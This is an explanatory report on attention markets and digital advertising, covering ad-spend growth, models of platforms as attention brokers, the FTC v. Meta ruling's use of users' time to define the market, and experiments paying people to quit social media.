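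Advertisers have kept buying internet advertising. American revenue from it rose from $139.8 billion in 2020 to $189.3 billion in 2021, according to the annual count by the IAB and the accounting firm PwC. Advanced Television's *Creator advertising now a core media channel* (2026) reports that it reached $294.6 billion in 2025, up 13.9% in a year. Inflation explains only a small part of that growth. Programmatic advertising, the part Hwang expected to collapse, grew faster than the total, rising 20.5% in 2025 to $162.4 billion, according to Writtenly Hub's *US Digital Advertising Hits a Record $294.6B, With Creators at the Center* (2026).

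Advertising revenue is also growing worldwide. WPP Media, one of the largest buyers of advertising, forecast in *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) that global revenue would grow by 8.9% in 2026 to $1.3 trillion, excluding American political advertising. By December it had raised its growth forecast to 11%, according to Business Quarter's *Global advertising growth forecast rises to 11%* (2026). In an October release that appears in Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026), the research firm WARC forecast growth of 11.9%, after 10.0% in both 2024 and 2025. These totals include television, posters and newspapers as well as online advertising.

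Six years of growth are strong evidence against an imminent crash, but weaker evidence against the claim that advertisers overpay. Mortgage lending also grew until shortly before it collapsed. The better reason to doubt the comparison is that mortgage securities lasted for years, and banks had borrowed heavily to hold them. When their value fell, the losses spread from one bank to the next. An advertiser uses up its impressions at once and has no debts tied to them. If it learns it overpaid in March, it can spend less in April. Overpricing could therefore last a long time, or shrink gradually, without a crash. In 2026 a review of the book's Italian edition on the trade site TVREV carried the headline "Why Attention Is A Bubble That Won't Burst".

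Hwang's worry about publishers has come closer to the truth. Rijo (2026), in *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026*, reports that social media, search and retailers' own sites now take 66.4% of global advertising, while publishers' advertising revenue is shrinking by 2.4% in a boom year. According to Advanced Television, advertisers are moving their money to places where they can connect spending to results. That doesn't answer Hwang, because eBay could also connect its spending to results, and its ads hadn't caused most of them.

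### Keeping a rival off the screen

Hwang worried about advertisers that pay for attention they don't get. A seller may also pay for attention so that a competitor can't have it. Prat and Valletti (2022), in *Attention Oligopoly*, model platforms as brokers that know what each user likes and sell access to that user to established and new sellers, who compete for it. When fewer platforms control access, advertising can become more expensive, new sellers can get less of it, and consumers can be worse off when they shop.

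In a simplified example, a shopper already knows one shoe shop, which expects to make $10 from them. If the shopper hears of a new, cheaper shop, each shop can expect to make only $3. The new shop would therefore pay up to $3 to advertise to this shopper, and the established shop would pay up to $7 to keep the ad from reaching them.

Suppose the shopper uses three independent platforms, each with one ad slot to sell. The new shop needs only one slot to reach the shopper. To keep it out, the established shop has to outbid it on all three platforms, which costs at least $9 to protect $7, so it gives up. If one company buys all three platforms, it can offer the established shop all three slots for $6. That is twice the $3 the new shop would pay, and it leaves the established shop $1 better off than letting the rival in, so the shopper never hears of the cheaper shoes.

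The harm from a merger between platforms depends on how many separate ways advertisers have to reach each person. Advertisers lose one of those ways for every user if the two platforms have the same users, but lose none if the platforms have no users in common. A competition authority would therefore need to know which platforms each person uses, as well as how large the platforms are.

In *Attention Oligopoly*, a comment on an early version of the model, Parker and Bruni object that the model may not capture how platforms work in practice. In the model, a platform can profit by threatening to give new sellers visibility. Real platforms sell a huge number of ad slots in automatic auctions, and a seller that wanted to hide a rival from someone would have to outbid it repeatedly. Small advertisers also seem to reach people. Half the advertisers in Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment had spent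 less than about $13,500 on Meta in the previous eight weeks, and a tenth had spent less than $850.

But those figures cover only advertisers that bought places, so they cannot show how many new sellers the prices kept out. The experiment found that small advertisers would lose much more than large ones if Meta could no longer use purchase data from other websites. A privacy rule that restricted such data might therefore protect established sellers too, whatever its effect on users.

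### The audience as a commodity

Prat and Valletti's brokers sell access to people, and the idea that media companies do this is older than the internet. In 1977, the Canadian economist Dallas Smythe argued in *Communications: Blindspot of Western Marxism* that the main product of commercial broadcasting is its audience, which broadcasters gather and sell to advertisers. In his account, the programmes are a "free lunch", like the snacks bars used to put out to keep customers drinking. Smythe also claimed that viewers work for the advertisers without pay, because they learn what to buy while they watch.

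The British sociologist Graham Murdock gave the main reply a year later. He thought Smythe had mistaken American commercial television for the media in general. Cinemas, record companies and book publishers earn most of their money from their audiences, and some public broadcasters carry no advertising. Murdock also objected that Smythe treated programmes as mere bait and said little about the ideas in them, which may matter more to a society than who paid for the broadcast.

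Murdock's first point still holds, since people pay for Netflix and newsletters. But Smythe described the advertising-funded part of the media well, and that part has grown enormously. He used the word "sell" more loosely than he admitted, because a broadcaster cannot hand over its viewers, who are free to leave the room during the advertisements. In 1984 the media scholar Eileen Meehan argued that the networks actually sold ratings, the estimates of how many people were watching. The viewable impression is a similar product, a measurement that buyers and sellers have agreed to trade because they cannot trade attention itself.

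### What money can buy

Goldhaber argued that money cannot reliably buy attention, and he was right about individual viewers. An advertiser that wins an auction may have half of its banner appear on someone's screen for a second while that person looks at something else.

An advertiser that buys many impressions can budget for clicks with some confidence, because the share of impressions that lead to clicks varies less in larger purchases. If each impression has a 1% chance of a click, a thousand impressions should bring 10 clicks, but an advertiser could easily get 7 or 13. A million impressions should bring 10,000 clicks, and the total will usually fall within about 100 of that if the 1% figure is correct.

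Money less reliably buys attention for whatever message an advertiser chooses. Some campaigns in Wernerfelt and colleagues' study paid over forty times as much as others for an extra customer, probably in part because some products and advertisements are far more appealing. This fits Goldhaber's example of an audience paid to listen to the phone book. Advertisers also rarely pay the audience directly. They pay a platform that people already visit to see friends' photographs or find the answer to a question, and they get a little of the attention that those things attract. Many advertisers evidently think this is worth buying at $38 for an extra customer.

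## FTC v. Meta: measuring a market in users' time

Before a court can decide whether a company has too much power, it has to decide which companies compete with it. For free services, that means finding out where people would go if a service got worse. *FTC v. Meta* examined this question in unusual detail. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, accused Meta of illegally protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had allowed both purchases. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, after a trial of more than six weeks. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) relies largely on measurements of how people divide their time between apps.

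### Attention markets and the FTC's narrower claim

Some legal scholars had argued for years that competition law should recognise markets in attention. In his 2019 article *Blind Spot*, Tim Wu argued that authorities overlooked these markets because they were used to looking for prices in money. He proposed asking how users would respond if a service showed them more advertising, rather than if it charged them more. John Newman argued in *Regulating Attention Markets* that people exchange their attention for free services, so the law can treat extra advertising as a higher price. On this view, Facebook and Instagram already competed for attention in 2012, although Instagram was then a photo app without advertising.

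Wu also had a small part in the case. He, the law professor Scott Hemphill and Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes prepared a presentation that Hemphill used to urge officials to investigate the company. Hemphill later became the FTC's expert witness, and Boasberg doubted that Hemphill had weighed the evidence with an open mind.

The FTC claimed that Meta had a monopoly of "personal social networking", meaning apps that people use to keep up with friends and family, rather than a monopoly of attention. It put only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe in this market, and classed TikTok and YouTube as entertainment. Meta replied that it competed for users' time and attention with at least TikTok and YouTube. Wu had developed the idea of competition for attention to strengthen enforcement, but it was more useful to Meta here, because the more widely a court defines that competition,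 the smaller any one company's share becomes.

Boasberg also held that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial. The statute the FTC sued under lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and he read this as excluding past violations. He accepted that the four apps the FTC grouped together might once have been a separate market.

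### A price increase for something free

Courts often define a market with the hypothetical-monopolist test. They ask whether a company that controlled a group of products would profit from a small, lasting price increase, usually to about 5% above the competitive level. If so, the group is a market. If too many customers would leave, the market has to include whatever they would switch to. In Boasberg's example, a company that controlled all pencils might lose money by raising the price because people would buy pens, so pencils and pens would belong in the same market.

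Facebook and Instagram are free, so their price cannot rise by 5%. Boasberg instead considered their quality-adjusted price, which rises when a service gets worse but costs the same. He asked whether a company that controlled both apps would profit from making them about 5% worse than they would be under competition, for instance by adding advertisements.

Suppose people spend 1,000 hours on the two apps and see 20 advertisements an hour, or 20,000 in total. If the company raises the number to 21 an hour and the price per advertisement stays the same, it earns more only if people still spend more than about 952 hours. A 5% drop in use would make the increase unprofitable. For users who spend an hour a day on the apps, that is three minutes less, and they wouldn't have to delete either app. Boasberg therefore looked at whether people would cut back rather than whether they would quit.

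The arithmetic works because advertisements are easy to count. Quality is harder to measure, and one more advertisement an hour does not make an app 5% worse. A court would also need to know how good the apps would be under competition. Boasberg acknowledged that nobody can observe the test's result, but thought the test was still useful for deciding what to look for.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes in a summary of the ruling that the judge appeared to accept the idea of a quality-adjusted price, even though the FTC's evidence did not persuade him. A future plaintiff might therefore be able to use a decline in quality as direct evidence of monopoly, which is close to what Wu and Newman wanted.

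The FTC's main evidence of a decline was that Meta had steadily raised its ad load. But Meta's own experiments suggested that users mind ads only mildly. When Facebook showed no ads to a small group of users, they spent just 7% more time on it. Meta estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80% would make them use Facebook only 3% more often. In Europe, where regulators require Meta to offer ad-free versions, fewer than one user in 10,000 had subscribed to them, at €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 in the app.

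Boasberg also reasoned that Meta had probably always shown as many advertisements as users would tolerate. If it could later show more without losing users, the advertisements had presumably improved, and users had become more likely to buy something after seeing one. He could not believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years earlier. He acknowledged that the apps might still be worse than they would have been with more competition, but thought this would be hard to prove directly.

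### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

The FTC's description of Facebook and Instagram was partly out of date because the apps had changed so much. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos. Many of these were Reels, short videos from people the user does not follow, which an algorithm selects based on the user's interests.

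Boasberg's opinion attributes the change to several developments. Faster and cheaper mobile data made it practical to watch videos anywhere, and better AI could pick from millions of them to suit each viewer. Group chats gave people a more private place to share news. Friend lists became outdated as they filled up with people the user had met once or known at summer camp. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, was built around recommended videos. Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021 to stop its users leaving.

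The FTC argued that Meta had neglected friends' posts because its users had no alternative. Meta's internal documents suggested instead that it was running out of friends' posts to show. On a typical day, only about one in 20 active Facebook users shared an original post in the main feed. When Facebook increased friends' content by 20% in some people's feeds and reduced it by 20% in others', time spent on the app hardly changed in either group.

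Reels had a much larger effect. Meta introduced them to most Instagram users but withheld them from a control group. Users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. The head of Instagram testified that no other set of features in his 17 years at the company had done as well in such a test.

In surveys, users said they wanted more content from friends. Boasberg gave more weight to what they did, and concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted. The Reels experiment is good evidence that the videos hold people's attention, but weaker evidence that people are glad to have watched them, because users might want more content from friends and still find it hard to stop watching videos from strangers.

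### Where the time goes

Boasberg decided whether TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market mainly by looking at evidence of diversion, which is the shift of people's time to other apps when they use one app less. He thought the best single piece of evidence was a payment experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta.

List recruited 6,000 people and recorded how long they spent on each app on their phones. After four weeks, he randomly divided them into two groups. For the next four weeks, he paid the treatment group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and paid the control group a fixed weekly amount. The treatment group cut its use by about two-thirds.

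Among people paid to use Facebook less, YouTube gained the most time, followed by Instagram and then TikTok. Among those paid to use Instagram less, YouTube again gained the most, followed by Facebook and then TikTok. These rankings exclude web browsers, which people use to reach many different sites.

But people might have spent more time on YouTube because they already spent a lot of time there. List therefore calculated an indexed diversion ratio, which divides an app's share of the time people freed up by its share of their time before the experiment. Suppose someone used to spend 10% of their time on YouTube and now has ten hours to fill. If one of those hours goes to YouTube, the ratio is 10% divided by 10%, or 1, and the person has followed their usual habits. If two and a half hours go there, the ratio is 2.5, which suggests that YouTube is a particularly good replacement.

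| App that gained time | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| Instagram | 4 | – |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

No other app had a ratio much above 1. An app can have a high ratio without gaining much time. If it used to have 1% of someone's time, it would get a ratio of 4 by taking only 4% of the freed hours. TikTok and YouTube did well on both the ratio and the time gained. The close link between Facebook and Instagram gave the FTC's case some support, but the FTC had also put Snapchat in its market, and Snapchat had a lower ratio than TikTok or YouTube in both groups.

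Sudden interruptions produced similar results. When Meta's apps went offline for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the largest share of the extra time people spent on other apps, followed by YouTube. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok. Reels were still new, so most people who turned to TikTok had probably lost access to something other than short videos from strangers.

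India's government banned TikTok in 2020, which let List study a longer interruption. Indians' use of Meta's apps might have changed even without the ban, so he compared it with a synthetic control. This was a weighted average of other countries' use of the apps, with the weights chosen to match India's use before the ban. If, say, 60% of one country's figures and 40% of another's had followed India's closely until then, the same mixture afterwards would be an estimate of what would have happened in India without the ban.

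After nine months without TikTok, Indians' time on Facebook was up by more than 60%, compared with no change in the synthetic control. Their time on Instagram had risen by 150%, compared with about 25% in the control, so they were spending about twice as much time there as they otherwise would have. The ban lasted too long for these increases to be a brief reaction to an outage. However, Instagram added Reels in the same year, and its particular appeal to people who had just lost TikTok might explain some of the increase.

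TikTok also went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, just before a short-lived ban. During the outage, Americans spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram than on earlier weekends, depending on the data source, and 10% or 12% more on Facebook. YouTube's analysts found that people who tried and failed to open TikTok, then opened another app within five minutes, spent the most time on Facebook, then Instagram, with YouTube behind both. If TikTok and YouTube were entertainment and Meta's apps were a different kind of product, these people should have spent the most time on YouTube.

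Meta's expert or Meta itself produced much of this evidence, but YouTube had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many people preferred Facebook. The FTC offered no empirical evidence of its own about substitution. Boasberg was also impressed that Meta had spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024, which would have made little sense if TikTok posed no threat.

### Thirty percent or fifty-four

After Boasberg included TikTok and YouTube in the market, he had to measure Meta's share of it. Market share can be measured by sales when companies charge for their products, but these apps are free. He considered counting users, but most people use several of the apps. If everyone in a country used the same five, each would have a fifth of the market by that measure, even if people spent two minutes a day on one and two hours on another.

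The judge therefore chose total time spent as the best single measure. The companies usually measured their own shares this way, and apps can show more advertisements when people spend more time on them. With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30% of the time, too little to be a monopoly under American law.

Boasberg thought the case for including TikTok in the market was overwhelming but admitted that including YouTube was more debatable. Hemphill estimated that, with YouTube excluded, Meta had 54% of time, 59% of monthly users and 62% of daily users. Data from an outside firm put Meta's share of time at only 42%, though Boasberg trusted those figures less because they contained known errors. He concluded that even 54% did not show monopoly power, especially as Meta's share had fallen from an estimated 58% in 2022.

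The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting the FTC's appeal, objects that the judge required too large a market share. Several appeals courts have been willing to consider shares above 50%, and the institute argues that he should also have examined how hard it is for new companies to enter the market. The dispute matters because excluding one app from the market could bring Meta's share into the range where courts disagree.

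Measuring use by time also overstates the importance of video, as Boasberg acknowledged. If someone looks through friends' photographs on Instagram for 10 minutes and then watches a 30-minute video on YouTube, YouTube has 75% of that person's time. But if Instagram showed 8 advertisements and YouTube showed 4, Instagram would have two-thirds of the ad impressions. Boasberg answered this objection by checking the time figures against the numbers of users, but counting users treats a brief visit and a long one as equal.

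Neither measure shows how closely people were paying attention. The court therefore measured a market in users' time, which is easier to record than attention and seems closer to what Meta and its rivals track.

### Large changes and a small price increase

The most important limitation is that this evidence does not match the hypothetical-monopolist test, which concerns a small, lasting decline in quality. An outage removes the service completely but temporarily, and List's payments lasted only four weeks. Boasberg conceded that no evidence directly measured whether TikTok and YouTube would stop Meta from profiting by making its apps slightly worse.

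The American Antitrust Institute adds that List accepted under cross-examination that his $4 payment was equivalent to a 12% price increase, well above the usual 5%. A large increase can lead people to switch to products they would hardly consider after a small one. Many coffee drinkers would drink tea if coffee disappeared, but a 5% increase in the price of coffee might lead few of them to switch.

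Boasberg replied that real evidence is never perfect and that all of Meta's evidence pointed the same way. This agreement is a good reason to believe TikTok and YouTube are the main alternatives to Meta's apps. It is less helpful for estimating how many people would leave after a small change, because most of the experiments measured what people did when they went without an app entirely. A dozen studies of what people drink when there is no coffee would not show how they respond to a slightly higher price. The evidence about TikTok's growth is more useful because people who could still use Facebook chose to use it less. Meta estimated in 2021 that adopting TikTok reduced users' time on Facebook by 17% to 26%.

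Meta's advertising experiment implies that, in the earlier example, removing all 20 advertisements an hour would increase use by 7%, from 1,000 hours to 1,070. If each advertisement had the same effect, a twenty-first would reduce use by only three or four hours, far less than the 48 that would make it unprofitable. Taken alone, this suggests that a company controlling just Facebook and Instagram could profit from showing more advertisements, though Meta would presumably have done so already if that were true. Perhaps each extra advertisement annoys people more than the last, or selling more of them lowers the price advertisers pay.

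In their *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), economists who support the FTC draw a related conclusion from the 7% figure. If removing a burden hardly increases people's use of Facebook, Meta gains little by reducing that burden, which is consistent with monopoly power. Boasberg took the same figure as a sign that advertisements are only a small part of the apps' quality. Both readings are possible, so the experiment does not settle whether Meta has a monopoly.

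### The Cellophane fallacy

The FTC also argued that people's behaviour in 2025 was misleading evidence because Meta had already used its monopoly to make its apps worse. Economists call this problem the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court found that du Pont, a chemical company, had no monopoly because customers could switch from cellophane to other wrapping materials. According to the economists' brief, cellophane cost two to seven times as much as those materials. Critics think customers considered the alternatives only because du Pont had already raised the price of cellophane so much.

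Suppose a wrapping would cost $1 under competition, but a monopolist charges $3. At $3, many customers are close to switching to paper, so another 5% increase would drive them away. A court that tested this increase would conclude that paper competes with the wrapping, although hardly anyone would use paper if the wrapping cost $1. A monopolist normally raises its price until a further increase would lose too many customers, so a test that starts from its current price tends to make its market look competitive.

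Boasberg gives several reasons not to worry much about this. He thought an excessive price would not affect which apps people considered the closest alternatives. If Meta had been charging a monopoly price, people should have been less willing to move to its apps when TikTok went offline, yet many moved. The FTC's main example of an excessive price was advertising, and even removing all of it changed people's use by much less than TikTok had.

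These answers are reasonable for advertising but less convincing for other kinds of quality, such as better privacy or features that a rival might have forced Meta to develop, because nobody withheld those from a control group. Boasberg also argued that the fallacy is a risk only if Meta is a monopoly, which the FTC had not shown. That argument is close to circular, since the court was defining the market to help find out whether Meta was one.

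### What people were looking for

List measured where people's time went but testified that he could not say why they moved it. The American Antitrust Institute considers this a serious gap, because products belong in the same market only if people use them for the same purposes. It points out that if people read books during a power cut, that does not show that publishers compete with a streaming service. It also notes that Boasberg recognised before the trial that a market for time and attention has no obvious limit.

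In evidence for Meta, List also studied almost 50,000 users over 18 weeks to see which apps they used more when they spent less time on Facebook. YouTube had the strongest relationship of any single app, but games as a group had a stronger one. If competition for time were enough to put two services in the same market, it would be hard to explain leaving games out.

The FTC compared Meta to a town's only supermarket, which starts selling pet food. The supermarket competes with pet shops, but people still cannot buy groceries anywhere else. Likewise, Meta could compete with TikTok in short videos and still have a monopoly in sharing with friends. The economists' brief makes a similar point, that light beer and beer as a whole may each be a market. The FTC needed to prove that Meta had a monopoly in only one market.

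Boasberg thought the comparison to a grocery shopper who discovers pet food failed because people treated friends' posts and strangers' videos as substitutes. Users had moved from Meta's apps to TikTok before Meta offered Reels. The shopper would not normally buy fewer groceries, but in the Reels experiment, users with Reels spent less time on their main Instagram feed and slightly less on Stories, the disappearing posts where much of the remaining content from friends appears.

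This is strong evidence that the two kinds of content compete for time, but not that a video can serve the same purpose as a friend's post. Someone who watches cookery videos and misses a post about a cousin's baby has substituted one for the other in Boasberg's sense, but may still want the news. His better argument may be that people now get much of that news through private messages, so Meta's public feeds are no longer the only place to find it.

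### Competing for time and serving users well

Time spent is more useful for identifying Meta's rivals than for judging whether users benefit. If someone spends an hour on TikTok instead of Instagram, the two compete for that hour, whether or not the person enjoys it. But Boasberg also used time as evidence of quality. He inferred from the Reels experiment that users had got what they wanted, and gave little weight to surveys in which people's opinions of Facebook and Instagram had fallen.

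The judge had some reason to distrust the surveys. Meta's head of research testified that they mainly measured the company's reputation, and scores rose when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pledged much of his wealth to charity. Still, people would also spend more time on an app if using it had become a habit they regret. Experiments that pay people to leave social media can test this better than records of use, because researchers can ask participants how they feel without it.

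The question affects what competition can achieve. More rivals should be good for users if apps compete by becoming more useful. But if apps compete by becoming harder to put down, users might have plenty of choice and still spend more time than they would like on all of them. A finding that Meta faces fierce competition for users' time does not show which kind of competition it is.

### The appeal

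The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal. Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* that observers expected the ruling to be hard to overturn. Appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, and Boasberg had treated the market's boundaries as mainly a question of fact.

The FTC's opening brief in May therefore challenged his reading of the law as well. MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026) reports the FTC's argument that no other court has required it to prove a violation at the time of the final decision. The FTC wants the court to consider whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued in 2020. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the appeal in a brief led by the Texas Office of the Attorney General (2026).

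Meta responded in August by stressing how little of the content in its feeds now comes from friends, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta. The FTC pressed its case again in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The appeal was still pending in early December 2026.

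The date at which the market is judged could change the result. In September 2020 TikTok had about 93 million monthly users in the United States, compared with more than 170 million by the start of 2025. Instagram had only just added Reels, and Facebook did not yet have it. If the appeals court tells Boasberg to judge the market as it stood in September 2020, the recent figures for friends' content and TikTok's January 2025 shutdown will be much less useful to Meta. Older evidence would matter more, but there is less of it. One example is Meta's 2019 estimate that TikTok accounted for almost a quarter of the fall in users' time on Instagram over the previous year.

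## Paying people to leave social media, and what follows for the law

Judge Boasberg took the extra time people spent on Instagram after it added Reels as a sign that Meta was giving its users what they wanted. But people also spend time on things they find hard to stop, or that they would miss only because their friends are there. To find out how freely users give their attention, several teams of economists have paid people to leave social media or use it less. John List did this for Meta to see which other apps people would use. The other teams mostly wanted to know whether people felt better afterwards, and how much they would have to be paid to leave.

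### How people feel after they leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They advertised the study to 1.9 million people and randomly assigned 2,897 of them to leave or stay. Those who left scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

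Two of the four economists then helped run a much larger experiment with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off it for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Both groups knew they were in a study about leaving, so they had about as much reason as each other to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

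At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. On average, that is like 4 people in 100 feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result may be due to chance, because it fell short of the team's significance threshold after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. Leaving Facebook had about a fifth of the effect of psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, which improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

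The effect of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. This fits a common worry about young women and Instagram, but the team had not planned this comparison, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

People who left Facebook or Instagram spent most of the freed time on other apps. Among participants who let the researchers track their apps, those who left Facebook used it 37 minutes a day less but cut their total phone use by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram moved all of the freed time to other apps. The experiment therefore shows how Instagram compares with TikTok, YouTube and other apps, but provides little evidence of how people would feel if they put their phones away.

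Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook study, and fewer than 20,000 ended up in the main analysis. The researchers accepted only people willing to leave for $25 a week, so the sample left out those who value the service most. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, though the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text. The people who left did so while nearly all their friends stayed, and leaving may feel quite different when friends leave too.

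### Habit and self-control

People may use social media more than they want to even if leaving it has only a small effect on their mood. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021, revised 2022) tested this more directly. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A person has a self-control problem if they use more of something than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who takes up running and comes to love it has formed a habit but has no self-control problem.

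In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones to record how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers counted browser time as social media use, so their figures include some ordinary reading and shopping.

To test for habit formation, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour of use they cut over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. Without any habit, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

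To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits for their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people could not override a limit on the spot. Using the limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. People with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for limits, since they could cut their use without them.

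Participants understood their habits well enough to predict correctly that the payments would reduce their use even after the money stopped. But those who knew weeks ahead that payments were coming hardly cut back beforehand, although doing so would have made the later reduction easier. The control group also kept underestimating its future use, by about 4%.

The researchers then combined the two results in a mathematical model. If the limits completely removed people's self-control problems, those problems directly added 22 minutes of use a day. Extra use today also strengthens tomorrow's habit, so the long-run total in the model is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use. That figure depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. The effect also varies widely between people. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), self-control problems add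 less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The people paid $2.50 an hour, who were the most successful at cutting back, reported better concentration and less distraction. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

The study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic and before short videos had spread to most platforms. Its participants were volunteers, and when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose. One of the researchers, Gentzkow, had done paid consulting on lawsuits for clients including Facebook, though the findings are unflattering to the company.

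Estimates suggest that people use social media too much but still gain a great deal from it, so overuse alone does not show that they would be better off without it. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

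### What the price of quitting measures

Estimates of that kind usually come from asking people how much money they would accept to give up a platform. In the 2020 study of Facebook, the median answer was $100. That seems a lot, given that going without Facebook made people feel slightly better.

One explanation is that people lose out by leaving mainly because everyone else stays. Similarly, when the front rows at a concert stand up, the people behind them have to stand to see. Each would refuse a small payment to sit down and lose the view, but most might prefer a concert where everyone sat.

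In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for this pattern among American college students. In 2023 they asked 371 TikTok users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. To encourage honest answers, they explained that a computer would draw a payment at random and that only students who had asked for less would receive it. A student who would leave for $40 but asks for $80 misses a worthwhile payment if the computer draws $60, and asking for more never raises the payment.

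The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave the platform on their own. The researchers then asked about an arrangement in which all participating students at the university, including the respondent, would leave together. The average user was willing to pay $24 for this. Among 235 Instagram users, the average user wanted $47 to leave on their own and was willing to pay $6 to have all participating students leave.

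These answers are consistent. Let a campus where nobody uses TikTok count as zero. The second answer then puts the average user's position on a campus where everyone uses it at −$24. The first answer says that being the only one without it would be $55 worse than that:

−$24 − $55 = −$79.

TikTok users want $55 to leave because staying makes them $24 worse off, while being left out would make them $79 worse off. The $55 measures how much worse being left out is than staying, and a platform could increase it by making life harder for people who stay away. Instagram users want $47 to leave because staying makes them $6 worse off, while being left out would make them $53 worse off.

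Students who did not use TikTok gave similar answers. On average they would have given up $65 to have the others leave.

The researchers also asked users how much they would want for leaving after all the other participating students had been asked to leave as well. The average for TikTok was $39. If being without TikTok costs little once most others have gone, the four situations look roughly like this:

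| | Others use TikTok | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Student uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| Student does not | −$79 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, the student does better by using TikTok. But when every student reasons this way, they each end up at −$24 instead of zero. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) explain the trap with a similar table in an earlier draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They estimated there that a student would need to be paid $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave. Donaldson (2026) still uses those figures in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?*

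### How strong is the evidence for a trap?

Nobody has shut down TikTok across a campus to see whether students liked the result. The researchers said they would run a mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they never came close. They admit that their wording, which made a deactivation sound likely, was near the boundary of deception. Participants in the Instagram version put the chance of one at about 45%. Even if it had gone ahead, one randomly chosen student would have decided for everyone, so respondents could express disapproval of social media with little chance that their own answer would take effect.

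To test whether students simply disliked phones or technology companies, the researchers repeated the exercise with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users valued those apps even when asked to imagine everyone giving them up. A general dislike of technology is therefore an unlikely explanation, but students might still disapprove of TikTok in particular.

The results also vary with the question asked. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% had been willing to give up money to have everyone leave. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it and 46% had been willing to give up money. The Instagram trap also looks weaker in money terms, since the median user would have wanted $10 to accept a shutdown. Only about half the users agreed to take part, and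 those who refused to join the Instagram study were less likely to prefer a world without it.

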